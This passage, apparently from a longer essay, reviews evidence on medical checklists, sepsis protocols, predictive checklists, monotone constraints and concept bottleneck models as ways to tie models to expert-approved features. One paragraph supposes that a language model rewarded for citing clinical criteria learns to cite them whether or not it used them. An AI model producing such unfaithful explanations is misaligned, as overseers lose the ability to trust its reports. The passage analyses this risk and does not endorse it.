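Central venous catheters are tubes that end in or near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along them. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices: washing hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Before the programme, the units averaged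 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. Sixteen to 18 months after it began, they averaged 1.4. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units had no infections in that quarter.

All five practices were already official recommendations. The programme got people to follow them, and the checklist was only one of its tools. Each unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, put the supplies on a single cart and gave staff regular infection figures. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Staff also needed chlorhexidine on hand to follow the reminder to use it, but at the outset only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals had it.

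Pronovost and colleagues could not separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the intervention. They had no comparison group, and they did not have the resources to watch catheter insertions and see how often staff followed the checklist.

The surgical study had a similar design. Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterward, in hospitals from Seattle to rural Tanzania. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. The researchers also recorded how often teams carried out all of six basic safety steps, such as checking the airway and counting sponges.

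| Hospital | All six steps done, before | All six steps done, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

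Complications fell at every hospital, but the hospitals that improved most on the six steps did not have the largest drops. Hospital 5 had the largest drop even though it never completed all six. Better use of antibiotics probably explains most of that drop. The share of patients who received them correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

The result at Hospital 1 is harder to explain. Complications fell by about 40%, even though its teams were already doing nearly everything the researchers measured and simply continued to do so. The introductions and briefings may have helped, since the checklist required them and nobody could measure how well teams did them. Or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Having an observer in the room made no difference to the overall results, but staff without an observer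 still knew about the study. With about 500 patients in each period, some of the fall may also be due to chance.

### Smaller effects in Ontario, England and Brazil

Ontario's health ministry announced that from July 2010 hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals quickly adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. Across more than 200,000 procedures, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

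The checklist may still have helped, because the study's margin of error for deaths includes a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of dying. But it excludes the 43% reduction in the risk of death that a pooled analysis of earlier before-and-after studies found. People who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods in a reply published by Longwoods, and worried that patients might suffer because of the study.

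The disagreement may come partly from how much room the hospitals had to improve. Even in the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths at the richer sites, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. A review of 25 studies, summarised on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, found fewer complications with the checklist in poorer settings but no apparent effect in developed countries. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) is more positive, linking checklists to fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. But such a link can come from before-and-after studies, which don't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

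England's experience shows how much can change outside a checklist programme. More than 200 intensive care units joined a copy of the Michigan programme, called Matching Michigan, in four stages between 2009 and 2011. By the end, adult units had 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter days, almost exactly Michigan's figure. But because the units joined in stages, researchers could see that those still waiting were improving just as fast as those already in the programme. A simple before-and-after study would have made the programme look successful.

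Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme. Staff in 11 of those 17 credited the programme with little influence on how they worked. Only two of the 17 consistently used a checklist during insertions, yet hygiene was mostly very good because the government had been promoting the same practices for years. These findings don't overturn the Michigan result, since a later randomised trial elsewhere in the United States found that hospitals in the programme improved faster than the general trend.

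Another likely reason for weak results is that staff follow checklists less fully than hospitals report. After June 2010, Ontario's hospitals reported a province-wide compliance rate that never fell below 98%, though some individual hospitals reported lower rates. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found that staff at a children's hospital often failed to carry out individual items. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), which draws on observations of 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital, reports that the hospital's compliance figures came from a separate form, not the checklist itself.

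When researchers do measure completion, the results are hard to interpret. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed it and 57% higher for those whose teams didn't use it at all. Ignoring a list is unlikely to be so much more dangerous than never having had one, so teams probably skip it when a patient is very ill and time is short. The link between completed lists and good outcomes would then be partly due to easier cases.

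Training also differs between studies. Apart from the eight-hospital study, Urbach and colleagues found effects of that size only where hospitals combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of lists. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran a special effort or educational programme. A course on how to fill in the list may not change how a team talks. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a review of 300 studies, found that only 38% gave any description of how teams completed the list. Among those, the benefits were clearer for communication and safety culture than for patients.

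The trial in Brazil avoids several of these problems. In *Effect of a Quality Improvement Intervention With Daily Round Checklists, Goal Setting* (2016), Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues randomly assigned 118 intensive care units to routine care or to a programme in which a nurse read a checklist aloud on daily rounds, the team set goals, and a nurse followed up on unfinished items in the afternoon. In the programme's units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% under routine care. The programme's patients were slightly less ill on admission, and after adjustment the difference disappeared (odds ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26).

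The Brazilian trial of 6,761 patients didn't show that the checklist reduced deaths, and it is hard to blame that on staff merely ticking boxes. According to *CHECKLIST-ICU*, Critical Care Reviews' summary of the trial, staff used the checklist on about 91% of weekdays, and some care improved. Patients had a urinary catheter on 63% of days instead of 75%, and ventilators more often delivered the smaller breaths that protect the lungs. However, bloodstream infections from central catheters were equally common in both groups. The Brazilian checklist covered removing these catheters but, unlike Michigan's, not inserting them. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in deaths from 30% to 24%, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

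### Lists for diagnosis

A diagnostic checklist is closer to a rule about approved features, because it directs what a doctor thinks about. Some lists prompt the doctor to recheck the evidence, such as each part of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Others suggest diagnoses to consider.

The most encouraging results are for lists of the first kind. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (2015) summarises experiments by Sibbald and colleagues in which clinicians used a checklist to review a diagnosis they had already made. They made fewer errors, both in reading ECGs and in examining patients for heart valve disease, and the relative benefit held at every level of expertise. The same relative benefit prevents fewer errors for experts, because they make fewer to begin with. If a list removes a quarter of all errors, a novice who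 is wrong 40% of the time improves by ten percentage points, and an expert who is wrong 8% of the time improves by two. But these experiments give no sign that a list hinders experts, at least when they have reached a diagnosis before using it.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), a systematic review, found four studies of checklists. Accuracy was better with a checklist in two cardiology studies, but in another study a symptom checklist did no better than usual care. In the fourth, an emergency-medicine study, the researchers thought that lists could prevent errors by suggesting more possibilities. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainee oral and facial surgeons, reports no significant difference between those who had a list of possible diagnoses and those who didn't.

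Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested the effect of incomplete checklists. They gave 90 advanced medical students six simulated patients to diagnose. Some students had a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, but in half of their cases the list left out the correct one. These students were more accurate than a control group with no list when the correct diagnosis was listed, but no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less, when it was missing.

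So the value of such a list depends on how often it contains the answer, and the cases it misses are likely to be the unusual ones, like Meehl's professor with the broken leg. Unlike the students, who could write down a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, a model restricted to approved features can't use any others.

### Fixed protocols for sepsis

Protocols for sepsis go further and tell doctors how to treat the patient. In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported a trial of 263 patients at a Detroit emergency department. Half received usual care. For the other half, staff followed a six-hour protocol called early goal-directed therapy, giving fluids, drugs and blood transfusions in a set order until blood pressure and other measurements reached fixed targets. Of the usual-care patients, 46.5% died in hospital, compared with 30.5% of those on the protocol.

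Hospitals around the world adopted the protocol, and three much larger trials then retested it. In the American trial, ProCESS (2014), 21.0% of patients on the protocol died within 60 days, compared with 18.2% on a looser protocol and 18.9% under usual care. In ARISE (2014), run mainly in Australia and New Zealand, 18.6% died within 90 days with the protocol and 18.8% without it. In ProMISe (2015), run in England, the 90-day death rates were 29.5% with the protocol and 29.2% without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

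The most likely explanation resembles what happened with catheters in England. By 2014 doctors were spotting sepsis sooner and giving antibiotics and fluids early without a protocol, so the protocol had less to correct. On average, requiring doctors to follow it did not change how many patients died. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to hold an AI system to experts' rules, but the doctors in the usual-care groups had trained on much the same ideas as the people who wrote the protocol. They had no large store of useful patterns that the protocol stopped them from using, as a model might.

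### From operating teams to models

The success of checklists is poor evidence that a model should reason by list. Surgeons know that antibiotics prevent wound infections and still forget them or give them too late, and a checklist corrects that. A fixed formula doesn't have this problem, because if the time of the last antibiotic dose is one of its inputs, it uses that time in every case. Language models are a less clear case. They can overlook a detail in a long record, so a prompt to check each item might help them for much the same reason it helps people. But such a prompt sets a minimum and leaves the model free to use whatever else it finds, so it doesn't support forbidding everything off the list.

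The failures of checklists apply more directly to AI explanations, because they concern what an overseer can learn from a completed form. Suppose a surgical team carries out every check in 60% of operations and always ticks the whole form when it does, but also ticks the whole form in 95% of the operations where it skips something. A fully ticked form then raises the probability that the team did all the checks from 60% to only 61%. Ontario's overall compliance figures of 98% and above may have been about as uninformative.

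A language model's written explanation can have the same weakness. If developers reward the model for mentioning temperature, heart rate and the other criteria that clinicians accept, it may learn to mention them in every sepsis warning. The explanation would then look equally complete whether or not the model had relied on them. In Michigan, infection-control staff who didn't work for the intensive care units provided the infection figures, while Ontario's hospitals reported their own compliance.

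## Predictive checklists and fixed directions of effect

A predictive checklist, unlike a surgical one, converts the checked items directly into a prediction, and nothing off the list can change it. This is one of the tightest limits on the form of a rule. A monotone constraint is much looser, since it fixes only whether increasing a feature may raise or lower the prediction. Researchers have tested both mainly on structured data (tables of named measurements).

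### Counting ticks

Write x<sub>ij</sub> = 1 if item j is true of patient i, and λ<sub>j</sub> = 1 if item j is on the list (both are otherwise 0). A checklist with N items and a threshold M flags patient i when

Σ<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>ij</sub> ≥ M

Every item on the list counts the same, as in the equal-weight formulas that Dawes studied.

In an invented example, a hospital screens 100 patients for sepsis with a four-item checklist: fever, fast pulse, fast breathing and confusion. Thirty of the patients have sepsis.

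| Number of items | Sepsis patients with exactly this many | Other patients with exactly this many | Missed cases if M is this number | False alarms if M is this number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28 | – | – |
| 1 | 3 | 22 | 1 | 42 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

With M = 3, the checklist misses the 10 sepsis patients who have two items or fewer and wrongly flags 8 patients without sepsis. That makes 18 errors, the fewest at any threshold. But if a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 5 × 10 + 8 = 58 for M = 3 and 5 × 4 + 20 = 40 for M = 2, so the hospital should flag patients with two or more items.

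Counting every item equally can also lead to more errors. Suppose that, of the eighteen patients in the example with exactly two items, seven have confusion and fast breathing, and five of those seven have sepsis. A more complex rule could flag patients with this pair as well as anyone with three items. It would miss 5 cases and raise 10 false alarms, for 15 errors instead of 18. The checklist can't single out this pair because it counts confusion and fast breathing the same as fever and a fast pulse.

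### Searching for the best list

Panels of experts write most medical checklists by hand, and statisticians make others by rounding off the weights of a fitted formula. In 2021 Zhang, Morris and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, handed the job to an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some or all of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The programme chooses the items and the threshold that minimise

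l<sub>+</sub> + W l<sub>−</sub> + ε<sub>N</sub> N + ε<sub>M</sub> M

Here l<sub>+</sub> is the number of missed cases, l<sub>−</sub> is the number of false alarms, and W is the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed case (0.2 in the sepsis example). The two ε terms are so small that they only break ties. Among equally accurate checklists, the programme selects the one with the fewest items. If there is still a tie, it selects the one with the lowest threshold M, because staff can stop checking once they have M ticks.

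To count mistakes, the programme gives each patient a variable z<sub>i</sub> that must be 0 or 1. For a patient who has the condition, it requires

B z<sub>i</sub> ≥ M − Σ<sub>j</sub> λ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>ij</sub>

where B is a large constant. If the patient has fewer than M ticks, the right-hand side is positive and z<sub>i</sub> has to be 1, which adds one missed case to the total. A mirror-image condition counts false alarms.

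Users can add their own requirements in the same language. For example, Zhang and colleagues allowed at most eight items in their tests. A hospital could also require any list with an item about coughing to include one about fever, or cap the difference in false-alarm rates between men and women. For a continuous measurement such as blood pressure, the user supplies several candidate cut-offs and the programme picks at most one.

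One of the team's tasks was to shorten a 20-question screening form for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). With up to eight questions and four possible cut-offs per question, there are about 76 billion possible checklists, counting each threshold separately. The solver avoids testing each one by proving that whole groups of checklists cannot beat the best one found so far.

When time runs out before the proof is complete, the solver reports an optimality gap:

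gap = 1 − (lowest cost not yet ruled out) / (cost of the best list found)

A gap of zero means that no better list exists for the training data. For a heart disease dataset, the best list found had a training error of 13.6% and a gap of 54.5%. The solver had ruled out errors below about 6.2% (13.6% × 0.455), but a list with an error between 6.2% and 13.6% might still exist. A panel that writes a list by hand has no such figure, so if the list does badly, nobody knows whether the panel or the format is at fault.

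### Where a short list is enough

Zhang and colleagues compared their checklists with logistic regression, which gives each item its own weight, and with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and can represent complicated combinations. They balanced each dataset so that half the cases had the outcome, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The table gives error rates on patients held out of training. The last column is the checklist's error minus the error of the better of the other two models.

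| What the model predicts | Patients | Checklist | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD diagnosis | 594 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% | −0.6 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 16.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% | −0.9 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 9,766 | 33.9% | 33.0% | 36.6% | 0.9 |
| Death in hospital after cardiogenic shock | 8,815 | 22.6% | 21.6% | 26.3% | 1.0 |
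| PTSD on the full questionnaire | 873 | 8.7% | 8.0% | 4.6% | 4.1 |
| Death in hospital | 21,139 | 29.2% | 25.0% | 28.0% | 4.2 |
| Death after dialysis-type treatment for kidney failure | 1,722 | 33.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% | 8.5 |

On four tasks, the checklist scored within about a point of the best richer model. The readmission checklist has only six items, such as an admission in the past year, a stay of at least eight days and uncontrolled pain, and it flags anyone with three of them. On the other three tasks, the checklist scored four to nine points below the best richer model.

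The boosted trees were sometimes a weak comparison. On the readmission data, their error was 13.9% on the training cases and 36.6% on new ones, which suggests that they had fitted noise in the training data. Better-tuned trees might have made the checklists look worse. Both richer models also received measurements already converted into yes-or-no items, so the last column doesn't reflect any information lost in that conversion. That loss can be large. When Zhang and colleagues split every ADHD measurement at its median, the checklist's error was 17.1%, compared with 0.5% when the programme could select from four cut-offs.

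Some of the loss in performance may come from the search rather than the checklist format. Given up to an hour per problem, the solver proved its answer optimal only for ADHD. For kidney failure, the optimality gap was 82%, so the solver had not ruled out a checklist with a training error of about 5% instead of 30%. Such a checklist probably doesn't exist, since a solver's lower bound on error is often well below the best achievable error, but the 8.5 points are not a firm estimate of the loss caused by the format.

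Limits on errors also hold less well for new patients than for those used in training. For the PTSD form, the programme minimised false alarms while missing no more than 5% of cases. The resulting eight-item list missed 4.7% in training and 6.3% in testing, and agreed with the full questionnaire on 90.9% of new patients. The list for the kidney data exceeded its fairness limits by much more. Zhang and colleagues divided patients into six groups by sex and race, and required the list to miss at most 20% of deaths in any group and to keep the groups' false-alarm rates within 15 points of each other. Among new patients, it missed 50% of deaths in the worst-served group, and false-alarm rates differed by up to 38 points. Without the fairness limits, these figures were 62.5% and 54.5 points, and adding the limits raised the overall false-alarm rate only from 52.6% to 55.1%. With about 350 test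 patients spread over six groups, some of these rates must be based on very few people.

### When the computer writes the items

Zhang's programme needs somebody to supply the candidate items. Makhija, de Brouwer and Krishnan (2022), in *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data*, let the programme set each cut-off anywhere on the scale. They tested it on sepsis in intensive care, using five samples of 2,200 patients. The checklist was right for 63.7% of patients, a neural network for 65.0%, and answering "no sepsis" every time for 62.8%. The checklist found 40% of the sepsis cases and the network 48%, so both were of some use, but neither had learned much from these data. A small loss of accuracy is weak support for a restriction when the unrestricted model is barely better than a constant answer.

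Images, free text and continuous monitoring are harder to turn into checklist items because they have no columns to split at a threshold. *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming* (Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan, 2024) uses neural networks to produce the items. During training, each item has a probability instead of a tick, and the system calculates the probability that at least M items are true. If three items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and M is 2, this probability is about 0.80. It changes smoothly as the networks change, so ordinary training methods can improve it. After training, the system turns the item probabilities back into ticks.

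The new checklists were about as accurate as neural networks without the checklist format. The checklist identified medical abstracts about tumours with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for the comparable network. It predicted deaths in intensive care with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 76.1%, though a network with access to all the features reached 80.0%. On the sepsis table, where the items were already named measurements, the new method did no better than the old one.

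These results keep the checklist's form but lack expert approval, because no clinician chose the items. The mortality checklist had 20 items, and Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of learned items can become unclear. In a test with handwritten digits, the correct rule required, in part, that the second digit be odd. The system learned no item for "odd". One item responded to a horizontal line or slight curve in the upper half of the image, and another to a vertical line. An overseer could count the checked items and still not know the rule. Concept bottleneck models deal with this by having people name the intermediate items first.

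### Fixing the direction of an effect

A monotone constraint removes no feature and sets no weights. If doctors believe that a more advanced cancer never improves a patient's chances, the constraint requires that

f(x with stage b) ≤ f(x with stage a) whenever b > a

where f is the predicted chance of survival and everything else about the patient stays the same. In boosted trees, the training procedure enforces this by rejecting any branch that would raise predicted survival for the higher stage.

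Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested fixed directions of effect at Stanford on the records of 85,432 patients who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and about 75% were. To choose the constraints, the researchers asked five clinicians how a rise in each feature would affect survival if nothing else changed. They then discussed the features on which most of the five agreed with a clinician on the team. This left nine features that were expected to lower survival as they rose: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the highest level of the blood marker PSA before treatment, and two grades describing how abnormal the cancer cells look. The other 14 features, including insurance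 and neighbourhood income, stayed in the model without constraints.

The unconstrained model's predictions violated these expectations even after training on 68,345 patients. The researchers set every test patient's stage to the same value, averaged the predicted survival, and repeated this for each stage. The averages should have fallen steadily, but they went up and down, including at stages that many patients had. The constrained model's averages fell as expected. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

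To see whether this depended on the amount of data, Vallon and colleagues retrained both models on training sets of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 random samples of each size. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, where the clinicians' knowledge made up for the shortage of data. At every larger size, the two models were about equally accurate but still disagreed about individual patients. This disagreement shrank as the training sets grew, but it levelled off above zero.

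The clinicians' directions did not reduce performance because they were compatible with the data. To test whether boosted trees are flexible enough to perform just as well under almost any constraint, the researchers reversed all nine directions, so that older patients and those with more advanced cancer had to have better predicted survival. Performance was significantly worse at every training size.

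This study is the best evidence in the section that a constraint can leave capability intact, but it covers one disease, and the constraints were mild. The clinicians approved nine directions of effect that most doctors would consider obvious, and nobody removed a feature because its relevance was doubtful. Both models were also tested on patients from the same national database, so the results don't show whether the constrained model would generalize better to another population.

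### Could clinicians tell the difference?

If clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations, developers might train models directly on clinicians' preferences, much as they train chatbots on people's ratings. Vallon and colleagues showed six clinicians 36 patients each, 216 in total. For each patient, two bar charts showed the five features that mattered most to each model and the size and direction of their contributions, as estimated by SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into one contribution per feature. The clinicians chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

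Participants chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance, and they were equally confident whichever model they chose. The researchers had even picked pairs of models whose explanations differed unusually strongly.

Vallon and colleagues instead emphasise that clinicians were more likely to pick the constrained model when the two models' SHAP values for a patient were further apart. Each extra unit of distance raised the odds by about a third (p = 0.031). They take this as early evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the contrast is large enough. This evidence is thin, because clinicians could show this trend and still prefer the wrong model when the contrast is small.

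The problem may lie as much with the charts as with the clinicians. A wrong direction of effect becomes visible when someone changes a patient's stage and the prediction moves the wrong way, but a chart of one patient's five largest contributions doesn't show this. The survey asked the clinicians directly about directions and yielded far more usable knowledge.

### Many models with the same score

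Two models can disagree about patients and still be equally accurate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied such disagreements in medical imaging, health records, language and other fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training. They found that models trained identically except for these numbers could behave quite differently on stress tests, such as images from another type of camera.

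A monotone constraint need not reduce accuracy when several models fit the data equally well. Suppose a hospital records two measures of cancer stage, S and T, on the same scale, and they are equal for every patient in the training data. Models that predict risk from S, from T, and from 2S − T give identical predictions for these patients, so no test on patients like them can tell the models apart. But the third model lowers the predicted risk when T rises and S stays the same, which no doctor would accept. The constraint rules out that model without changing any predictions on the training data. The choice of model affects predictions only for patients whose two measures differ.

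D'Amour and colleagues conclude that making models meet the requirements of an application need not reduce their ordinary test performance, and the prostate study fits this well. But underspecification may not be the whole explanation. Vallon and colleagues also suspect noise in the data, to which flexible models remain vulnerable even with large training sets.

Sometimes, however, the unwanted pattern improves predictions on the available data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every highly accurate model for those images would use the ink, so forbidding it would lower the test score, even if the resulting model worked better for patients no doctor had examined yet.

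A constraint can also leave capability unchanged and give no protection. At the first of the two imaginary hospitals described at the start, feature B raises the risk whether or not a patient has feature A. Requiring that B never lower the risk would therefore not change the two-feature rule, which would still fail at the second hospital, where B's effect is reversed.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

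Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes a much broader claim on the same basis, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that complex models often do no better than short rule lists or simple weighted formulas on structured data with meaningful features.

The technical part of Rudin's argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. With finite data, this set is often large and varied. When it is, it probably includes a simple model, though finding it may take a hard search like the one Zhang and colleagues carried out. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields, not as proof that every field has one.

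Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. A computer-generated rule list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two were about equally accurate. The rule list is also less prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain an error, compared with 3% of three-item forms. But COMPAS is a weak benchmark because it was designed by experts rather than a learning algorithm. Standard machine learning methods are a more relevant comparison, and Rudin reports that they don't predict reoffending much better either. The earlier evidence from transcripts suggests this is partly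 because the usual coded variables contain little for a complex model to find.

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked for a black-box model of loan default and an explanation of it. One team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. Rudin also reports that in work on New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but researchers found errors in the data because they could read the models, and correcting those errors improved predictions considerably. Benchmarks on fixed datasets can't measure improvements that come from correcting the data.

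### Studies that found a gap

Other comparisons support a weaker version of Rudin's claim. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores on seven structured datasets for boosted trees, logistic regression and single decision trees. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the cases in each class with fewer false alarms. The better of the two simple models trailed the boosted trees by 0.04 or less on five datasets, and by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. However, a single decision tree can grow too large to read, and some of the small gaps may come from such trees.

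The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of models were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but by a limited amount. The review also cites a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

A limited loss of predictive power can still matter. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose guessing is wrong half the time and the best complex model is wrong 10% of the time, an improvement of 40 percentage points. A simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong 14% of the time, so it makes 40% more mistakes than the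 complex model.

The gap also depends on which simple model is used in the comparison. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree method with a modern neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, gives this objection some support. Two newer methods, a boosted additive model and a search for compact equations, consistently did better than the others at predicting quantities. No method was reliably best for yes-or-no outcomes, and the best one couldn't be predicted from a dataset's characteristics. So someone who switches to an opaque model after one readable model proves inaccurate may have overlooked a better readable one.

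Large gaps are most likely when the outcome depends on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data, though they compete well on structured data, especially small datasets. The combination of confusion and fast breathing in the sepsis example is the simplest case, and an additive model that allows pairs of features could handle it. That model could not capture a pattern across six features.

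Most of this dispute is about the form of the model. Rudin's models are readable, but they may use any meaningful feature in the data. Rudin responds to the claim that black boxes find hidden patterns by saying that a transparent model might find the same ones. Doctors could then see those patterns and decide whether to believe them. A hospital that allowed only features its experts had already approved would prevent any model, readable or not, from finding patterns that depend on other features.

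## Making a model predict through concepts experts name

Rudin's readable models need data whose columns already mean something to people, but an X-ray has only pixels. A concept bottleneck model solves this by first predicting concepts that experts have chosen, and it can use every pixel to work out which ones apply.

### From pixels to concepts to a prediction

In 2009, researchers built models of this kind to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resize one internal layer to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept.

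One of their two tests was grading osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. Each training case has an image x, an outcome y (the severity grade) and labels c for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space in the joint. One part of the model, g, turns the image into ten predicted concept values. A second part, f, turns those ten values into a predicted grade:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Since f receives only the ten values, anything the model uses from the image has to pass through them. People have to label the concepts for training, but g predicts them for new patients.

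Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, g learns to predict the labelled concepts from images, and f learns to predict the grade from the labelled concepts. The two parts first work together when the finished model sees a new X-ray, so f has had no chance to adapt to g's mistakes. The sequential version trains g in the same way and then fits f to g's predictions, which lets f rely less on concepts that g predicts badly. The joint version trains both parts at once by minimising

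Σ<sub>i</sub> [ L<sub>Y</sub>(f(g(x<sub>i</sub>)), y<sub>i</sub>) + λ Σ<sub>j</sub> L<sub>C</sub>(g<sub>j</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>), c<sub>ij</sub>) ]

Here L<sub>Y</sub> is the penalty for getting case i's outcome wrong, L<sub>C</sub> is the penalty for getting its concept j wrong, and λ sets the weight of the concept penalties. With a very large λ, joint training amounts to sequential training. With λ at zero, the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an ordinary network with a ten-unit layer. In between, the model can move its concept values away from the labels wherever that improves the predicted outcome enough to outweigh the added concept penalty.

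The design also lets a person correct the model. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that f is

grade = 0.2 + 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

and the model reads an X-ray as narrowing 1 and spurs 2, which gives a grade of 2.0. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets spurs to 0. The grade drops to 1.0, and the radiologist did not have to know how the network reads pixels. The correction changes a value inside the model and makes no claim about what causes arthritis. Swelling might be a result of the disease, for example, and correcting the model's value for swelling could still improve its prediction.

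In Koh's knee model, f was a small neural network, which is much harder to read than this formula. A bottleneck names the intermediate values but doesn't make the rule that combines them readable.

### Knees and birds

The second test was identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs through 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. For the knees, the table gives the root mean square error, in units of the grade. For the birds, it gives the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

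| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network that predicts concepts and outcome side by side | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knees, the joint bottleneck was more accurate than the standard network. On the birds, it was 2.4 percentage points less accurate, and the independent version was 6.5 points less accurate. But the standard network was trained without the concept labels, so the bottlenecks had more information to learn from. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels but had no bottleneck. It learned to predict the concepts as a separate task, and its outcome prediction didn't have to go through them. Compared with this network, the joint bottleneck was 3.7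 points less accurate on the birds, and the independent version was 7.8 points less accurate. On the knees, the joint bottleneck's advantage shrank to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs, so most of its apparent benefit there probably came from the extra labels.

Knee grading also suits the design unusually well. Radiologists assign the grade by assessing these same concepts, so the concepts leave out little that affects it. A patient's pain would be harder to predict through them, because an X-ray can contain signs of pain that the grade doesn't reflect.

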